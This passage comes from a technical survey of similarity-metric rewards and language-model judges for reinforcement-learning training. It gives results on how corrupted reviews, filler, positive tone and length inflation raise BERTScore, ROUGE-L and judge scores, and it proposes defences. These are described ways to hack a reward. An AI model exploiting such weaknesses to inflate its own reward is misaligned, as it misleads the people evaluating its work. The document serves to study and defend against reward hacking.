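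### Corrupted answers

Xu and colleagues also damaged texts in several ways that should lower a score. The table shows the values of $d$ for reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, where the reference is another review of the same paper.

| Change to the review | BLEU | BERTScore | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a review of another paper | −0.34 | −0.57 | −3.99 |
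| Every other sentence deleted | −0.67 | +0.12 | −1.40 |
| Verdict reversed | −0.16 | +0.39 | −0.68 |
| Cut to about a tenth of its length | −3.78 | +1.33 | −0.96 |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | −1.28 | +0.84 | +0.05 |

BERTScore rose in four of the five cases. Reversing a verdict could sometimes bring a review closer to its reference, since reviewers often disagree, but that cannot explain why deleting most of the text raised the score. More likely, the score rose because BERTScore averages the best matches between tokens. The study used the RoBERTa-large version, and if unrelated tokens have high cosines in that model, missing content lowers the score only slightly, while the few remaining tokens all have good matches. The effect was strongest on reviews. Severe shortening clearly lowered BERTScore on only one of the seven datasets.

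A reward should also not rise when a rewrite adds nothing useful, and BERTScore did fairly well on this. Filler sentences left it unchanged on the ICLR reviews, and rephrasing clearly raised it on only one dataset, by 0.13. ROUGE-L was less consistent. On the classroom reviews, filler, rephrasing and exaggerated claims each raised it by nearly half a standard deviation, but rephrasing lowered it on the other six datasets.

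These results suggest that a policy trained on BERTScore could gain more reward by omitting content than by padding its answers. The right corruptions to test depend on the task. For medical answers, they might be a changed dose or a missing "not". Tetteh and Fleming's experiments with negated captions showed that an encoder can be largely insensitive to negation.

### Spread of scores and neighbour counts

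To measure noise, a designer can have a person or a model paraphrase one answer several times, score the paraphrases, and compare the standard deviation of their scores with that of a typical GRPO group. If the two are similar, GRPO will mostly reward differences in wording.

Rounding adds to this noise, especially in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.004 apart, so the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.0011. If a group's true scores have a standard deviation of 0.002, rounding accounts for roughly a quarter of the measured variance. Computing the cosines in 32-bit arithmetic, as Tetteh and Fleming did, avoids this.

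The neighbour test uses a fixed bank of references for other prompts. An output's count is its density score before division by $k$, so the average count would be $k$ if outputs followed the same distribution as the references. Individual counts would still vary widely, so the counts of held-out references are a better baseline than the average alone.

A rising count does not prove reward hacking, because a policy that learns the references' usual style also produces outputs closer to all of them. The warning is stronger if the gap between an output's score with its own reference and its average score with other references also shrinks, because the policy is then gaining reward from what all the references share.

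### Similarity rewards against trained scorers

Li and colleagues saw the stock definitions after training on BERTScore, as part of a comparison of several rewards. Their alternative, PrefBERT, is a 150-million-parameter network that takes the reference and the answer together as input and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. They trained it on about 19,000 rated answers. They also tested GRM-llama-3B, a reward model about 20 times larger that uses no reference. GPT-4 graded models of two sizes, and people graded the larger one.

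| Reward | GPT-4 grade, 1.5B model | GPT-4 grade, 3B model | Human grade, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated PrefBERT clearly above BERTScore, but human graders saw a smaller difference. The human evidence is also weak. The four graders were co-authors of the study, although they could not see which model had written each answer. PrefBERT's overall human grade of 3.36 is lower than its reported average on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one figure must be wrong. Formatting may account for some of PrefBERT's advantage, since 81% of the PrefBERT-trained model's answers used structured formatting, compared with 29% before training.

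When the policy was trained with GRM-llama-3B, a reward that doesn't measure similarity, it was writing answers of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, by step 60. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest grades, but people graded them much lower, so a designer who relied on GPT-4 would have missed the problem.

PrefBERT processes both texts together instead of comparing separate embeddings, so a hub in an embedding space cannot directly distort its score. But BLEURT also processes both texts together, and it gave high scores to the same hotel sentences for hundreds of inputs, so PrefBERT needs the constant-output test too.

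Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared judged rewards with word overlap on a different task. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the internal vector another language model produced while processing that text. For the judged rewards, a language model answered questions using only the reconstruction, then graded the answers against the original under a separate prompt. The overlap reward was an F1 score for matching names and numbers.

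| Reward | Main idea recovered | Details recovered | Names and numbers (F1) | Highly repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.8% |
| Judged main idea | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 | 3.1% |
| Names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | 1.2% |
| Both kinds of judged reward plus names and numbers | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 4.6% |

The judged reward improved the content much more, but the outputs matched fewer names and numbers. Qwen3-32B supplied both the judged rewards and the final content grades, so part of the gain could reflect its particular preferences. A separate test with GPT-4.1-mini as judge still found an improvement. After four rounds of training on the combined reward, scores for recovering the intent of harmful requests rose from 0.64 to 0.77. On summaries of patient notes, however, the share of reconstructions that gave the right sex fell from 96%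 to 70%, no better than answering without any reconstruction. The judged questions had rarely covered such details.

### Which similarity function to use

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, compute a similarity reward without a reference answer. A small language model reads an answer and guesses the instruction that produced it, and the reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. A generic answer should score badly because it could have come from many instructions.

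They compared several ways of measuring that similarity on RewardBench2, a test in which the reward has to pick the best of four answers and random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Similarity between instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| Rating from Qwen3-32B | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa-large embeddings | 27.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that word overlap did better because instructions are short and depend on exact words. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" can have similar embeddings, but swapping them changes the task. The result for cosine similarity is little evidence about current embedders, because RoBERTa-large was not trained to judge similarity. Closely related models also have the dominant coordinates that damage cosine rankings. A fairer comparison would include an encoder such as BGE-large.

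Training a seven-billion-parameter model with word overlap as the similarity function and a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model raised its average over five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6. Using the same small model as an ordinary judge raised the average to 63.5.

### The weaknesses of language-model judges

Language-model judges usually agree with people better than similarity scores do. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 for four of these judges and from −0.13 to 0.25 for BERTScore. But judges take much more compute, because they need a language-model call for each output, and Wang and colleagues' training setup scores 192 outputs per step.

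Small judges can also be unreliable. Llama 3 models asked to rank four answers had accuracies between 18.2% and 21.9% across three wordings of the request, all below chance. The accuracies were low partly because Wang and colleagues counted ties and badly formatted verdicts as wrong. Their method scored between 31.0% and 32.2% under the same kind of variation.

Larger judges are still easy to influence. Xu and colleagues tried rewrites that added no information, such as filler, hedging and a more positive tone. These significantly raised the score in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge. Making reviews more positive raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by as much as 1.74 standard deviations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored medical answers 1.18 standard deviations higher after another model had rewritten them from limited information. That result is less clearly a failure, because a capable model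 can answer many medical questions correctly without seeing the original answer.

Xu and colleagues call agreement with human ratings statistical alignment and resistance to such changes strategic alignment. To get more of the second, they propose a contrast between references. A language model splits each reference into separate claims and checks whether the output supports them. The score is

$$S=\text{share of its own reference's claims supported}-\text{share of unrelated references' claims supported}$$

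A generic answer supports about as much of one reference as of another, so it scores near zero. This scoring method resembles subtracting an average embedding, except that an output cannot earn extra credit by exaggerating a claim it already supports.

In theory, the score estimates how much information the output shares with its reference, which a rewrite cannot increase without new information. If the estimate of the average is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, a rewrite can raise the average score by at most $2\varepsilon$. But the error could be large for the strange texts that a policy finds in training.

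When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the claims, manipulation significantly raised this score in none of the 30 tests, compared with 20 when Haiku graded texts directly. The score also fell, as it should, in 34 of 37 tests with damaged texts. Both kinds of test are necessary because an insensitive score would easily pass the manipulation tests. A version that compared whole texts instead of claims also passed all 30 manipulation tests, but it missed 15 of the 37 kinds of damage. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy on either version, and they note that a policy could find manipulations outside their fixed list.

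In Pappone and colleagues' Elo ratings, the model trained with a similarity reward ranked above the one trained with a judge, so a judge is not always the better training reward.

### What a combination of metrics can catch

Combining metrics helps when they fail on different outputs. The fixed text that beat M2M100 on English–Japanese COMET led by 0.077 on that metric but trailed by 0.187 on chrF. Adding chrF to the reward with a weight above 0.41 would put M2M100's translations ahead on average. On the sentence that M2M100 translated worst, the fixed text's COMET lead was at least 0.278. If the chrF gap were the same there, the weight would have to be about 1.5, and the reward would then weight word form, which chrF measures, more heavily than COMET.

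Giving no reward to outputs below a minimum level of overlap with the reference removes the need to choose a weight. This rule would reject a text that shares almost nothing with the reference, but it could also reject a good paraphrase. A second encoder of a different design is another option, since hubs built for one encoder rarely work on dissimilar ones.

Adding a metric can also preserve something that the main reward does not capture. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, training on the two judged rewards alone lowered the F1 score for names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.211. Giving names and numbers 30% of the weight raised it to 0.228, while recovery of the main idea fell only from 0.341 to 0.334. An added metric does not always help, however, and adding ROUGE-L to Pappone and colleagues' similarity reward slightly lowered their model's rating.

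Preventing rewards for repetition may require a different matching rule rather than another metric. BERTScore allows many tokens in an output to match the same token in the reference, so ten copies of one correct word can receive high precision. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization* credits each step of a successful attempt only once, and Wang and colleagues' word-overlap score counts a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both texts. With this limit, ten copies of a word that occurs once in the reference would have a precision of 0.1. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training the three-billion-parameter model on BERTScore did not increase repetition, but training on ROUGE-L raised the share of repeated word pairs from 4.7% to 8.6%.

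Several metrics can miss the same error. When Xu and colleagues reversed the verdicts in the classroom reviews, ROUGE-L rose by 0.28 and BLEU by 0.63, while BERTScore barely changed. No positively weighted sum of these metrics would reliably penalise the reversal. Detecting it requires checking the verdict itself. Three of the four language-model judges gave the reversed reviews lower scores, by about one standard deviation.
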